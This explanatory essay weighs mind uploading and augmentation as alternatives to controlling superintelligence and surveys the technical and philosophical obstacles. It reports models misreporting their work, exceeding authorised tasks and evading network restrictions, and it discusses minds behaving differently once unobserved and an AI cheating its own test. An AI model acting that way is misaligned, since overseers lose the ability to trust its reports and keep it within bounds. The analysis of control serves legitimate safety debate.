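# Mind uploading as an alternative to controlling superintelligence: the argument, what it assumes about human values, and the case against it

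## Uploads, augmentation and the problem they are meant to solve

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would copy a person's mind from the brain and run it on a computer. For decades people discussed it mostly as a route to a very long life or as a puzzle about personal identity. AI companies are now trying to build minds far more capable than any human, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such minds will do what people want. Some people therefore propose uploading as a way for humans to become those minds themselves. They hope that uploaded people would keep their human values, so nobody would have to design values for an artificial mind. A related proposal, augmentation, would raise people's abilities while leaving them in their bodies.

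### Why control is hard, and where it stands

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Alignment means making a powerful mind pursue the goals that the people it affects, or its makers, want it to have. These groups may want different things, so a mind that serves its makers perfectly could still be disastrous for everyone else.

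Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its goals line by line. They reward behaviour that looks right to them, or to an automatic grader, and hope that the system learns to pursue what they had in mind. It may instead learn to produce whatever graders approve of. The difference matters when graders cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, which happens more often as systems become more capable. The overseers of a superintelligence would be like a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's losing move, but in nearly every subject at once. They might not get a second try, because the system could resist correction.

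OpenAI ran into a mild form of the problem in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, misreporting what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that it had also improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it remains hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

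On 20 September a different OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). Neither model was a superintelligence, and somebody noticed in both cases, but two and a half hours is a long time to leave a much more capable system running.

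The companies themselves now ask for limits. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worried that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it went far enough beyond human understanding. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies stand to gain from such warnings. The question is fair, because a firm that helps to write the limits can write ones that suit it. But shelving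 a product costs money, so the decision to shelve Astra is better evidence of real concern than the essays are.

In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, Altman wrote that the limits he proposed could rise "as human capabilities grow", but he did not say how those capabilities would grow. If the danger lies in the gap between machine and human ability, people can narrow that gap by limiting machines or by increasing human ability. Advocates of uploading and augmentation want to increase human ability.

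### How an emulation would be made

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. The person, or copy of a person, that runs as such a model is an upload, and the biological person it came from is the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the classic roadmap for making an emulation, put together at Oxford after a workshop of neuroscientists, microscopists and computing experts. Its survey of equipment is long out of date, but its definitions are still the ones to start from.

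The central distinction is between simulation and emulation. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same input, it gives the same output within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f once the two systems' states are matched one to one. So a chatbot trained on a woman's letters might simulate her conversation quite well, but it would not emulate her brain, because no part of it would correspond to the brain's workings. More recordings would not fix this. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a lifetime of recorded sights, sounds and actions comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits, whereas a brain has at least 10^14 connection strengths, distributed among 10^22 possible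 connections.

The definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny initial difference between the original and the model grows until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that meets this standard will not necessarily do what the original would have done, but it will do something the original might have done.

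Technicians first preserve the brain chemically, perhaps stain it, and cut it into pieces small enough to image, keeping track of how the fibres connect across each cut. Microscopes scan the pieces. Software then reconstructs the brain from the images by correcting distortions, filling in lost data, tracing every cell, finding the synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another), sorting the cells into types and storing the result in a database. Each cell and synapse is given a mathematical model of how it responds to signals, with settings that the software estimates from the scan. Finally, a computer runs all the models together, connected to a simulated or robotic body that has surroundings to act in. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected an upload with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought that very crude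 eyes and fingers might be enough to make life worth living.

Nothing in this list requires knowing how intelligence works. Hanson compares uploading to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly agree, but add that researchers would need to know a good deal of low-level neuroscience to tell which data matter, and to understand something of higher functions to test whether the emulation works.

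The plan also depends on scale separation, the assumption that at some level of detail it is safe to ignore everything smaller. Software that mimics an old computer, for example, can track the bits and ignore the currents in the chips. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains don't either, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell, but this was only an educated guess.

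Brain emulation could succeed to varying degrees. A working model of a brain part or brain algorithm is a partial brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the retina was a promising early target, and noted that engineers could use partial results in AI. Their levels of success for whole brains range from a model that shows generic activity, such as sleep and waking, through one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, to an "individual brain emulation", which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. They also list three further levels, which they decline to analyse: filling the person's social role, having conscious experience and being the same person. The list does not include values by name. Resembling one brain more than any other is a loose standard, so an emulation could meet it, keep most of the person's memories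 and skills, and still care about somewhat different things.

The original brain would probably not survive uploading. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes destructive uploading, which takes the brain apart, from nondestructive uploading, which leaves it alive, and gradual uploading, in which tiny devices replace neurons one by one. He reports that many people expect destructive uploading to come first. Sandberg and Bostrom give reasons for this expectation: a living brain moves with every heartbeat, and magnetic resonance imaging cannot resolve anything in living tissue below about 7.7 micrometres, while the thinnest nerve fibres measure 50 nanometres or less.

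Chalmers thinks an upload would be conscious. He considers a patient whose neurons are replaced one by one with parts that do exactly the same job, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness were lost along the way, it would either vanish when a single tiny part was replaced or fade while the patient kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. Those who hold that consciousness is essentially biological reject his conclusion. Chalmers is much less sure that the upload would be the same person. If the scan left the original alive, it would be natural to call the upload a copy, and it is odd to suppose that destroying the original would turn the copy into the original person. Neither puzzle settles whether an upload would act on its original's values, which is a question about behaviour, but both matter a great deal for who would volunteer.

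### What a mind in software can do

An upload could run faster than a brain. Its speed-up factor is the number of years it lives through for each calendar year. Hanson worked through an example with a factor of about 260, in which an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall lives under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. At that rate, the upload would do five years of thinking in a calendar week. The rest of the world, including ordinary computers, would seem slower by the same factor. But the factor depends entirely on hardware and can fall below one. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2005 simulation of 10^11 highly simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, that took 4.2 million seconds of computing, or about seven weeks, to simulate one second of activity.

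An upload could also copy itself. Raising and training a contract lawyer takes decades, but an uploaded one could make a second as soon as someone paid for another machine, and both would be ready to work. The two would share every memory up to the moment of copying and diverge afterwards. Hanson considered the ability to copy the most consequential property of uploads, but he also saw that a thief who obtained one copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves in secret.

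Because an upload's state is data, its operator could pause it and restart it later, and the upload would notice only that the clock had jumped. It could travel over a communication line. If its machine were destroyed, it could be restored from a back-up and would lose only the time since the last save.

Speeding up, copying or backing up an upload takes only the file and a machine to run it on, but editing a mind to improve it requires knowing what its parts do. Emulation was attractive because nobody would need to know this. Hanson expected that, with such limited understanding, people's minds would remain much the same, whatever they added on the outside. Uploads would have a far better way to learn, since they could try a change on a copy and go back to the saved version if it went badly, though this raises the separate question of what the copy is owed. Without such edits, a thousand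 copies of a good engineer running at 260 times normal speed would be formidable, but each would still think like that engineer. It is not obvious whether speed and numbers alone would make such a group a match for a superintelligence, or whether it would also have to edit itself.

### Augmentation

Augmentation means raising the abilities of living people by implants, genetic changes or other means, without copying them. Hanson's essay already distinguished it from uploading. He imagined "cyborgs", biological brains with artificial extras such as local information banks and visual pre-processors, and observed that the extras could do far less without the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise do not call it emulation when someone keeps attaching software to a brain until most of the person is outside it.

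An augmented person remains one person in one body. Nobody can copy her or restore her from a backup, and her neurons fire no faster than before unless somebody replaces them. Chalmers concludes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up the biological core entirely in the long run. But augmentation requires no copy that could contain errors and no scan that kills the patient. Some people also prefer it because it may come sooner. Gradual uploading blurs the boundary, since a patient halfway through has a brain full of implants and would ordinarily be called augmented, but becomes an upload once the last neuron is replaced.

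### Where the idea comes from

The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that people would replace their brain cells with synthetic parts, and science fiction took up stored minds from the 1950s on. The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea to a wide readership with *Mind Children* (1988), in which a robot surgeon opens a patient's skull, scans the brain and replaces it with software bit by bit. A 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle worked out what it would take to map a whole brain with electron microscopes. Hanson's 1994 essay then asked what would happen to society if uploads arrived before human-level AI, which could happen because writing a mind from scratch might prove harder than copying one. The link to the problem of control was explicit by 2012, when Carl Shulman gave a talk titled "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?"

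Interest picked up again from about 2023, as AI advanced. Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to whole brain emulation, describes the work of a group that has set out to replace the 2008 roadmap with a revised one. Neuroscientists are divided. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, says that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions the subject, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. The suspicion has some basis, since biologists published the wiring of all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and nobody has yet managed to emulate the worm's brain activity in a computer.

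## The argument that uploaded humans could take the place of an aligned AI

Advocates of uploading would copy human values along with the mind that holds them, instead of writing them down or training a machine until it seems to have them. In the online discussion *A world of competing human emulations*, Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of machine learning, suspects that a person's values are about as complex as her whole mind, so that the only way to find out exactly what she would want is to run the mind. If he is right, every written list of values leaves something out. A commenter replied that there may be facts about how to turn a person's muddled wishes into consistent preferences, in which case an AI could apply those facts without copying anyone. Wyeth's case for uploading doesn't depend on settling this. If uploads discover that they need an AI to work out what they really value,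 he says, they will have plenty of time to build one after the present danger has passed.

Laid out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Technicians can copy a person faithfully, so that the upload thinks and acts as its original would.
2. They can do so before anyone builds a superintelligence that people cannot control, and their research does not bring that superintelligence any closer.
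3. The upload starts with its original's values.
4. It keeps those values while it speeds up, copies itself and edits its own mind.
5. Enough people share in the power that uploads gain.
6. The future stays open to correction, so that people can still notice a mistake and undo it.

Conclusion: humans keep control of their future, and nobody has to design an AI's values.

Premises 1 to 4 would only show that some human ends up in charge. A dictator could satisfy all four by uploading himself faithfully, early enough and with his values intact, so premise 5 is needed to rule him out. Premise 6 is needed because a large and well-meaning group can also be wrong, and a generation that knows better will not replace minds that never age.

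The argument needs all six to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 per cent. An advocate can fairly answer that aligning a superintelligence also requires many steps to succeed, and that uploading only has to be more promising than that, or worth pursuing as well.

The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion, because even if uploads come first, somebody may still build a superintelligence afterwards. Alexey Turchin's undated working draft, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, lists this problem first and credits it to Bostrom, among others. Uploads would have to outmatch the later AI, align it, forbid it or develop alongside it, and each of these options gives a different version of the argument.

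### Everyone keeps up by uploading

In the most hopeful version, people in general upload themselves and become as capable as the AIs around them. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg presents this as the purpose of Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company that works on brain emulation. He writes that on the present path, a few laboratories build opaque AI systems and everyone else hopes they are aligned. He says a successful upload would feel like the person it came from, would never fall ill or die, and could run fast enough to keep up with AI. Most importantly, in his view, it would be "aligned, with your values". So far, Eon has produced a simulated fruit fly, which the company describes as still "very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*,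 the biologist Bing Wen Brunton urges great care in interpreting such work.

An upload that shares Ann's values is aligned with Ann but perhaps not with her neighbours, so the alignment Andregg promises protects people in general only if they can upload. He also promises that uploads will be editable, and anyone who can edit a mind can edit its values. We can't infer how fast an upload would think from his remark that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, because a computer performs many operations to imitate a single neuron.

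Eon's aims are also in tension with premise 2. One of the three uses Andregg lists for emulation is discovering the algorithms for intelligence that evolution found. Those algorithms would be just as useful to a company that wanted to build an AI without uploading anyone. The mission on Eon Systems' website, "emulating human-scale intelligence", is broad enough to cover either project.

Chalmers makes a philosophical case for joining the faster minds by eliminating the alternatives. Once such minds exist, people could die out, live apart from them, live among them as inferiors or become such minds themselves. Few people want to die out. Living apart would cut people off from whatever the rest of the world discovers. Living as inferiors may be unworkable, since the machines would run enormously faster, and it would make human lives matter much less even if the machines cared only about human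 happiness. That leaves integration, which in the long run means giving up the biological brain. Chalmers bases this argument on self-interest, and he thinks it less clear that integration would be morally better than creating some superior species.

The argument explains why people might want to become uploads, but not how they could. As Chalmers allows, people might integrate only after someone had built a superhuman AI by other means, perhaps because its makers had designed it to value helping people catch up. In that case its makers would already have aligned the AI, so uploading would be a benefit of solving alignment and could not replace it.

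Once the technology was well tested, Wyeth would upload a small group of more than ten people, and "eventually perhaps everyone". A commenter asked why the first uploads would bother with anyone else once they had power. Wyeth replied that he could not be sure even of his own place, but that if he were among the first, he would probably try to upload a lot of rationalists in the second batch, meaning members of the online community where the discussion took place. This does little to reassure people outside that community. Those who had to wait could fall behind very quickly. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes the world of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which uploads dominate the economy while some biological humans live at its margins on income from investments.

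Even universal uploading might not be enough. Another commenter imagined a company staffed by uploads whose rival builds minds from scratch that can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a human. Wyeth suggests several ways the uploads could win. Governments could ban the rival, or the uploads could start with a modest lead and learn to improve themselves with almost no change to their values. He trusts the uploads to work out the details. That trust is reasonable only if they are still recognisably themselves when they do so, and if they respond to competition by redesigning their minds, each redesign is another chance for their values to change. This version therefore needs all six premises, and it depends most on premise 4 because the uploads would have to keep up with rivals indefinitely.

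### A few researchers run fast

A much smaller project would upload a handful of scientists and run them fast enough to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. In a ten-minute talk, David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, set out a plan for making the uploads. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might work before 2040, given unlimited funding. He then discussed it with Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and an organiser who posts as jacobjacob in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

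Jacobjacob argues that uploading gives people a third way to make the future go well, besides slowing down AI and making alignment research more productive. People could upload the researchers and run them faster, without otherwise changing them. OpenAI once proposed something similar, called Superalignment, in which it would build an automated alignment scientist. But that plan was circular, because people would have to trust the automated scientist's results before they knew how to align it. A faithful upload of a respected researcher might avoid this problem, because her colleagues would have years of experience of her honesty and would know the usual ways in which people go wrong. Thiergart cautions that this reason for trust is only as strong as the emulation is faithful.

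Uploads would speed up alignment research less than they would speed up thinking. If n uploads run with a speed-up factor of s for t calendar years, they do n × s × t years of thinking. Ten uploads at Hanson's factor of 260 would therefore do 5,200 years of thinking in two calendar years. But alignment researchers also train and test AI systems, and the computers they use for this would run no faster than before. Suppose a project would take an ordinary team nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for computers. At a factor of 260, the thinking would take less than a fortnight but the waiting would still take a year, so the project would finish about ten times faster, not 260 times. The team could think about something else while it waited, or buy more computers, but it would still have to observe how real systems behave.

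Turchin expects even less from speed, estimating that running an upload 1,000 times faster would raise its performance by roughly the logarithm of 1,000, which is 3 or about 7 depending on the base. If he is right, a fast researcher would mostly get stuck sooner on the same problems as a slow one. Memory may be a more basic obstacle. Jacobjacob recalled hearing Dalrymple say that an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories, if the software did not reproduce the way synapses change. Such an upload might give excellent answers to single questions, but it could not run a research programme because it would keep forgetting the results.

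Uploads could make AI safer even if they didn't solve alignment themselves. Developers who train an AI on human judgements need people to supply them, and fast uploads could supply far more for the same money. Uploads would also compete with AI for work, which might weaken the incentive to build more capable systems. And a society that had to stop criminals from stealing and enslaving uploads would already be policing its large computers, so it would have a better chance of catching a dangerous AI project. But uploads could also speed up AI development. Firms that built computers to run uploads would have more computers on which to train AI, and an economy full of uploads would grow faster and have more to spend on AI research.

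If the uploads design an aligned superintelligence and somebody builds it, the uploads will have designed an AI's values, which the plan was meant to avoid. Using uploads as fast researchers postpones the alignment problem and gives it to people who are better placed to solve it. That would be very valuable if the alternative were to face the problem unprepared next year. But everyone else would still have to hope, as they do now, that a small group of experts gets it right and has their interests at heart.

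This version promises less, so it needs weaker assumptions. Premises 1 and 2 still have to hold in full, but only for a few people. Premises 3 and 4 can be weaker, because the uploads have to stay honest only until the work is finished and don't have to stay the same forever. But at a speedup of 260, they would live through 520 years during a two-year project, and nobody knows what a person would care about after that long. Premise 5 becomes urgent only at the end of the project, because whoever knows how to align a superintelligence also gets to decide whom to align it with. If they choose badly and their AI cannot be stopped, premise 6 fails as well.

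### Uploads as police

Turchin is more pessimistic. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and that only another AI could stop people from building one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed such an AI, an "AI Nanny" that would watch over the world. But Goertzel's Nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees, so its makers would face the problem of controlling it. Turchin instead wants a Nanny with roughly human intelligence. He describes alignment as a problem between two agents, a human and an AI, who represent values differently and have very unequal power. He argues that the situation would be much simpler with a single agent, and that an upload comes close to this because the human has become the AI.

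In Turchin's plan, the organisers choose a person with extensive training in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, who is happy for many copies of herself to exist and for others to restart them often. After preparation that may take years, they upload her, test the upload and correct its faults as they find them. Turchin considers the ability to correct faults the great advantage of uploads, since he expects any error in other designs to be fatal. The upload then serves as the operating system for most of the world's computers and forms a surveillance network that can stop dangerous projects in advance. It would struggle to make itself much more intelligent, because its code would take up about 10^15 bytes, far more than it could hold in a working memory no larger than a human's.

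Turchin acknowledges that humans abuse power, become corrupt, revolt and suffer from mental illness, and that an upload policing the world might come to feel like a prisoner or a slave. His main answers are testing and "scaffolding" by narrow AI, meaning software built for particular tasks. Neither does much to prevent the abuse of power. Tests only show how an upload behaves while the testers can still switch it off, and it may behave differently once they can't. Turchin also claims that an upload could not hide its thoughts, because they take the form of inner speech. But people also do a lot of thinking without words, and someone would first have to learn how to read inner speech from simulated neurons.

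The problem of two agents also arises between the Nanny and everyone else. The Nanny may agree perfectly with the woman it came from, but billions of other people are much weaker than it and never chose it. If its values are not theirs, it makes little difference to them that it used to be human. They might be safer than they would be under an alien AI, which is a serious point in the plan's favour, but they would have no more say in what it did.

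Turchin offers the Nanny as a temporary measure, so something has to come after it. According to the essay *A path to human autonomy*, nobody can count on delaying an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, for more than a handful of years. The essay grants that a sufficiently powerful AI could enforce a halt by coercing everyone, though this would sacrifice much of the good the future could hold. A Nanny strong enough to maintain the halt indefinitely may also be strong enough to refuse to give up control, while one too weak to coerce everyone would leave only a few years to solve alignment or upload everybody else.

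The police version replaces premise 5 with trust in one person, or in whoever selects her, so almost everything depends on premise 6, though premises 1, 2 and 3 are still needed. Premise 4 is easier to satisfy than when everyone tries to keep up, because the Nanny is not supposed to improve its mind, but its values must survive for as long as the ban lasts. Turchin doubts premise 2. He calls uploading "catastrophically lagging" and finds two substitutes more plausible. One is software that imitates what each part of a human mind does without copying any brain in detail. The other is a group of people with narrow AI tools, probably inside an organisation such as the US National Security Agency. The second may or may not be a sensible way to prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't support the argument for uploading.

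### Power spread out from the start

Franco Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, objects to guardians of every kind. His paper, written for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, responds to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under that proposal, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people were smarter and readier to agree, and its highest goal would stay fixed however often it redesigned itself. Cortese doubts that anyone could build such an AI, because a mind that can think what humans cannot is bound to be unpredictable. He also thinks it wrong to let any single agent decide humanity's fate or to tie a thinking machine to values it did not choose.

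Cortese thinks the danger lies in relative superintelligence, meaning one mind's lead over the others it deals with. If everyone became superintelligent together, nobody would have such a lead. He therefore wants a "seed AI", one that can redesign itself, to raise human intelligence along with its own. The AI would improve itself in steps. After each step, it would devise a test, rather like the Turing test, to compare its intelligence with that of humans, then find a way to raise human intelligence to approximately the same level using neurotechnology, biotechnology or nanotechnology. It would take the next step only once people had caught up. Its lead would never be more than one step, so the safety of the scheme depends on the steps being small.

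Biology makes it hard for people to keep pace with an AI. An AI can change itself by rewriting a file, but changing a brain requires knowing which changes would help and having tools that can alter living neurons. Cortese's remedy is gradual uploading, since people whose brains had become software could edit themselves as easily as the AI could. They would still have one handicap, because he believes that changing too much at once might break the continuity between their past and future selves, which an AI need not care about. In his argument, uploading is a way to catch up rather than the starting point, and people might take the first few steps by augmentation alone.

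Cortese claims that this avoids having to design goals that survive endless self-modification, but it doesn't avoid it entirely. The seed AI has to treat raising human intelligence as a necessary part of improving itself. Because it could improve itself without doing so, its makers must give it that goal, and the goal must survive each redesign. Cortese could reply that this is much less to ask than a complete and permanent set of human values, because the goal has to last only one step at a time, after which people as clever as the AI can check that it is still there. This is a good reply as long as the AI, which designed the test, hasn't learned to cheat on it.

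Equal intelligence would not guarantee equal power either. An upload who could afford a million copies of herself would have far more power than an equally clever one who could afford only one, though Cortese treats intelligence and power as roughly the same. Equality also would not protect anyone if attack became much easier than defence. Cortese stresses that a superintelligence could invent weapons that lesser minds cannot conceive of, and his scheme would give that ability to everyone, including people who enjoy cruelty. Wyeth answers a similar worry about uploads by saying that the rest would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. That may work if a cruel person needs years and accomplices to do great harm, but it would come too late if that person could act quickly and alone.

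Premise 5 matters most in this version, and it has to hold at every step, not just at the end. If it does, it supports premise 6, because many independent minds can catch one another's errors and no single mind can silence the rest. Premises 1 and 3 matter only once people begin to upload. Premise 4 matters less than in other versions, since Cortese wants people to be free to revise their values. Only his proposal and universal uploading are meant to give people in general a say in shaping the future. Of the two, only Cortese's avoids a period when everyone else depends on the goodwill of the first few uploads.

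Instead, it has a problem with timing, which is premise 2 in another form. A seed AI that waits for billions of people to catch up will lose to one that doesn't wait. Cortese considers an international ban on seed AI, modelled on the treaties that govern weapons of mass destruction. He concedes that it would be less effective than those treaties, because anyone who broke it successfully might become too powerful to punish. He suggests that a worldwide surveillance system could help by catching offenders before they finished. But if slow and equal progress needs that protection, whoever runs the surveillance system will have much more power than everyone else.

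## What must be copied for a person's values to come across

Nobody knows which parts of a brain hold a person's values, so technicians could not scan only those parts. They would have to copy everything that affects how the brain works and count on the values coming across with it. Premise 1 therefore depends on how much detail that takes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list many details an emulation might need in their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, including the wiring, the proteins in each cell, cells other than neurons, hormones and the rules by which connections change. They think only experiments can show which of these are necessary.

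### Fast thought and slow chemistry

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple argues that a scan can skip most of what a brain contains, including the DNA, gene networks and scaffolding inside its cells. People can react within a fraction of a second, and each reaction passes through many neurons, so a single neuron must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can cross the tiny gap at a synapse but can't diffuse much further, so all other fast signals must be electrical. Electrical signals need a difference in voltage, which in brain tissue can exist only across a membrane. Dalrymple concludes that all the fast computing happens in membranes and synapses.

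Dalrymple argues that a scan needs more than the shapes of the neurons and a map of their connections, because neurons' membranes contain different proteins. These proteins turn incoming chemicals into electrical signals, shape those signals, end them and release chemicals at the far end of the cell. He expects at least dozens of kinds to differ in ways that matter, such as whether they excite or inhibit the cell and how quickly they act. A scan would have to measure the density of each kind all over each neuron.

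The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has a hypothesis that would make copying a mind easier. He suggests that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, that each type behaves in roughly the same way at every synapse, and that a neuron's type can be identified from its shape. Dalrymple doubts this. He thinks that learning changes how many receptors (the proteins that receive chemical signals) each synapse has, and that much of what people remember depends on how those numbers differ between synapses. The disagreement matters a great deal for values, because Ann and her neighbour presumably have the same types of neuron. If their different experiences mainly changed their receptors, a scan of Ann's brain that recorded only shapes and types could produce a fully functional human mind that had lost much of what made it Ann's.

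Dalrymple put the chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle at about 70 per cent, and the chance that glia, the brain's other main class of cells besides neurons, would be one at about 30 per cent. Thiergart had pointed out that glia affect how synapses transmit and how fast signals travel along a neuron. Dalrymple replied that glia probably do this through their own membrane proteins, and that glia lie inside the volume technicians would scan anyway. But somebody would still have to model what glia do with those proteins, and Sandberg noted that researchers have studied glia much less than neurons.

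The argument from reaction times covers only thinking as quick as a reaction. A commenter objected that most of what people care about takes longer than five minutes. Over minutes and days, neurons change how strongly they affect one another (plasticity), and some of the chemistry is slow. Another commenter mentioned the worm *C. elegans*, which learns about temperature partly by changing the signalling inside a neuron. That change takes several hours and requires the cell to make new protein.

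Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) gives the example of taste aversion. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food afterwards, but not if it feels sick within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study found a likely cause in two chemical changes in neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste and fade after about three and eight hours respectively. Someone who tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time, without considering what had happened five hours earlier, might be unable to explain their behaviour. An upload could do without taste aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar chemistry makes an idea easier to recall three hours after using it than a day later, and an uploaded scientist would be worse off without that effect.

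A scan of dead tissue shows how strong each connection was at one moment, but not how it would have changed. If the software kept every connection fixed, the upload would be like H.M., who after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953 still remembered much of his earlier life and could follow a conversation, but soon forgot having had it. The upload would also be unable to learn new movements by practice, which H.M. could still do.

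It could still do some thinking. People who have never thought about an upside-down purple tree can answer questions about one by combining things they already know. One participant guessed that a gold medallist uploaded on her way into a mathematics olympiad would do about as well as she would have in person. A commenter replied that she had done most of the figuring out in the months of practice beforehand.

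Dalrymple agrees that uploads made by any method he knows would probably be unable to learn. They might still solve hard problems if people can break any such problem into pieces small enough to solve without remembering the others, a hypothesis called factored cognition, which he is very unsure about. He also doubted that uploading would save the world even if uploads could learn, which was partly why he was not working on it.

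Fixed connections would at least stop experience from changing the upload's values. But Ann changes her mind when she learns that she was wrong, and an upload that couldn't do so would lack something she presumably cares about. A rule for learning would let the upload change its mind, but if the rule is slightly wrong, the upload may start with Ann's values, pass every test and then move away from them as it learns, in ways that Ann would not have.

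### What a scan would cost

To see membrane proteins, Dalrymple would use expansion microscopy. Technicians infuse pieces of brain with a material that swells, much like the filling of a nappy, until the tissue is many times its original size and a light microscope can pick out the synapses. They can also attach fluorescent tags to particular proteins. In 2023 he worked out roughly what the microscopes for a whole human brain would cost:

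1. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding them 11 times in each dimension multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope covers about 10^-14 cubic metres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10^14 microscope-seconds.
3. Ten years contain about 3 × 10^8 seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 600,000 microscopes.
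4. At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

The total leaves out research and running costs, and it covers only one scan of each piece of tissue. To tell dozens of proteins apart, technicians would need either tags that combine several colours, like a barcode, or many rounds of washing out one set of tags and adding another. Dalrymple was not sure that the chemistry of the combined tags would work. Ten rounds would mean scanning everything ten times, which would take ten times as many microscopes or ten times as long. Mass production would lower the price of the microscopes. Sandberg calculated that if the price fell by a fifth with every doubling of the number built, the last microscopes would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. That is optimistic, because laboratories already own such microscopes, so some of the doublings have already happened.

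X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, can pass deep into tissue and scan it much faster. The brain would still have to swell to 1.9 cubic metres, because the X-ray images show nothing smaller than about 300 nanometres. Scanning a cubic millimetre takes about 600 seconds, and Dalrymple assumed engineers could cut this to 60. One X-ray beamline would then need a little over 3,000 years, so about 300 of them could finish in ten. At $10 million each, they would cost $3 billion.

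Without the tenfold speed-up, the scan would cost $30 billion. A worse problem with the cheap scan is that X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of tag, so they would show the shape of each synapse and almost nothing about its proteins. Technicians would have to use the slower method on samples from every area of the brain, learn how shape relates to protein density, and then predict the proteins everywhere else. If shape predicts the proteins poorly, the scan will lack the information that Dalrymple thinks a wiring diagram leaves out.

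Estimates have since fallen sharply for mice but hardly at all for people. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, expected that checking the wiring of one mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, because people have to find and correct the mistakes made by neuron-tracing software. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks that better software and tissue methods could now reduce the cost of the entire mouse wiring diagram to about $100 million. He estimates that a first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, assuming that software does nearly all the checking. Recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron, and at that rate a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would cost about $8.6 trillion.

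Schons guesses that a complete human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and be possible by the late 2040s, though he says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. His central guess is lower than his price for a first wiring diagram, which he calculated at today's equipment costs, so the guess seems to depend on equipment getting cheaper. He also warns that scientists may need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few.

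### What researchers have managed so far

An emulation needs a record of what the neurons do, a map of how they connect and a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues compared progress on all three in five species. The neuron counts below come from the web version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Species | Neurons | Activity recorded at once | Wiring | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
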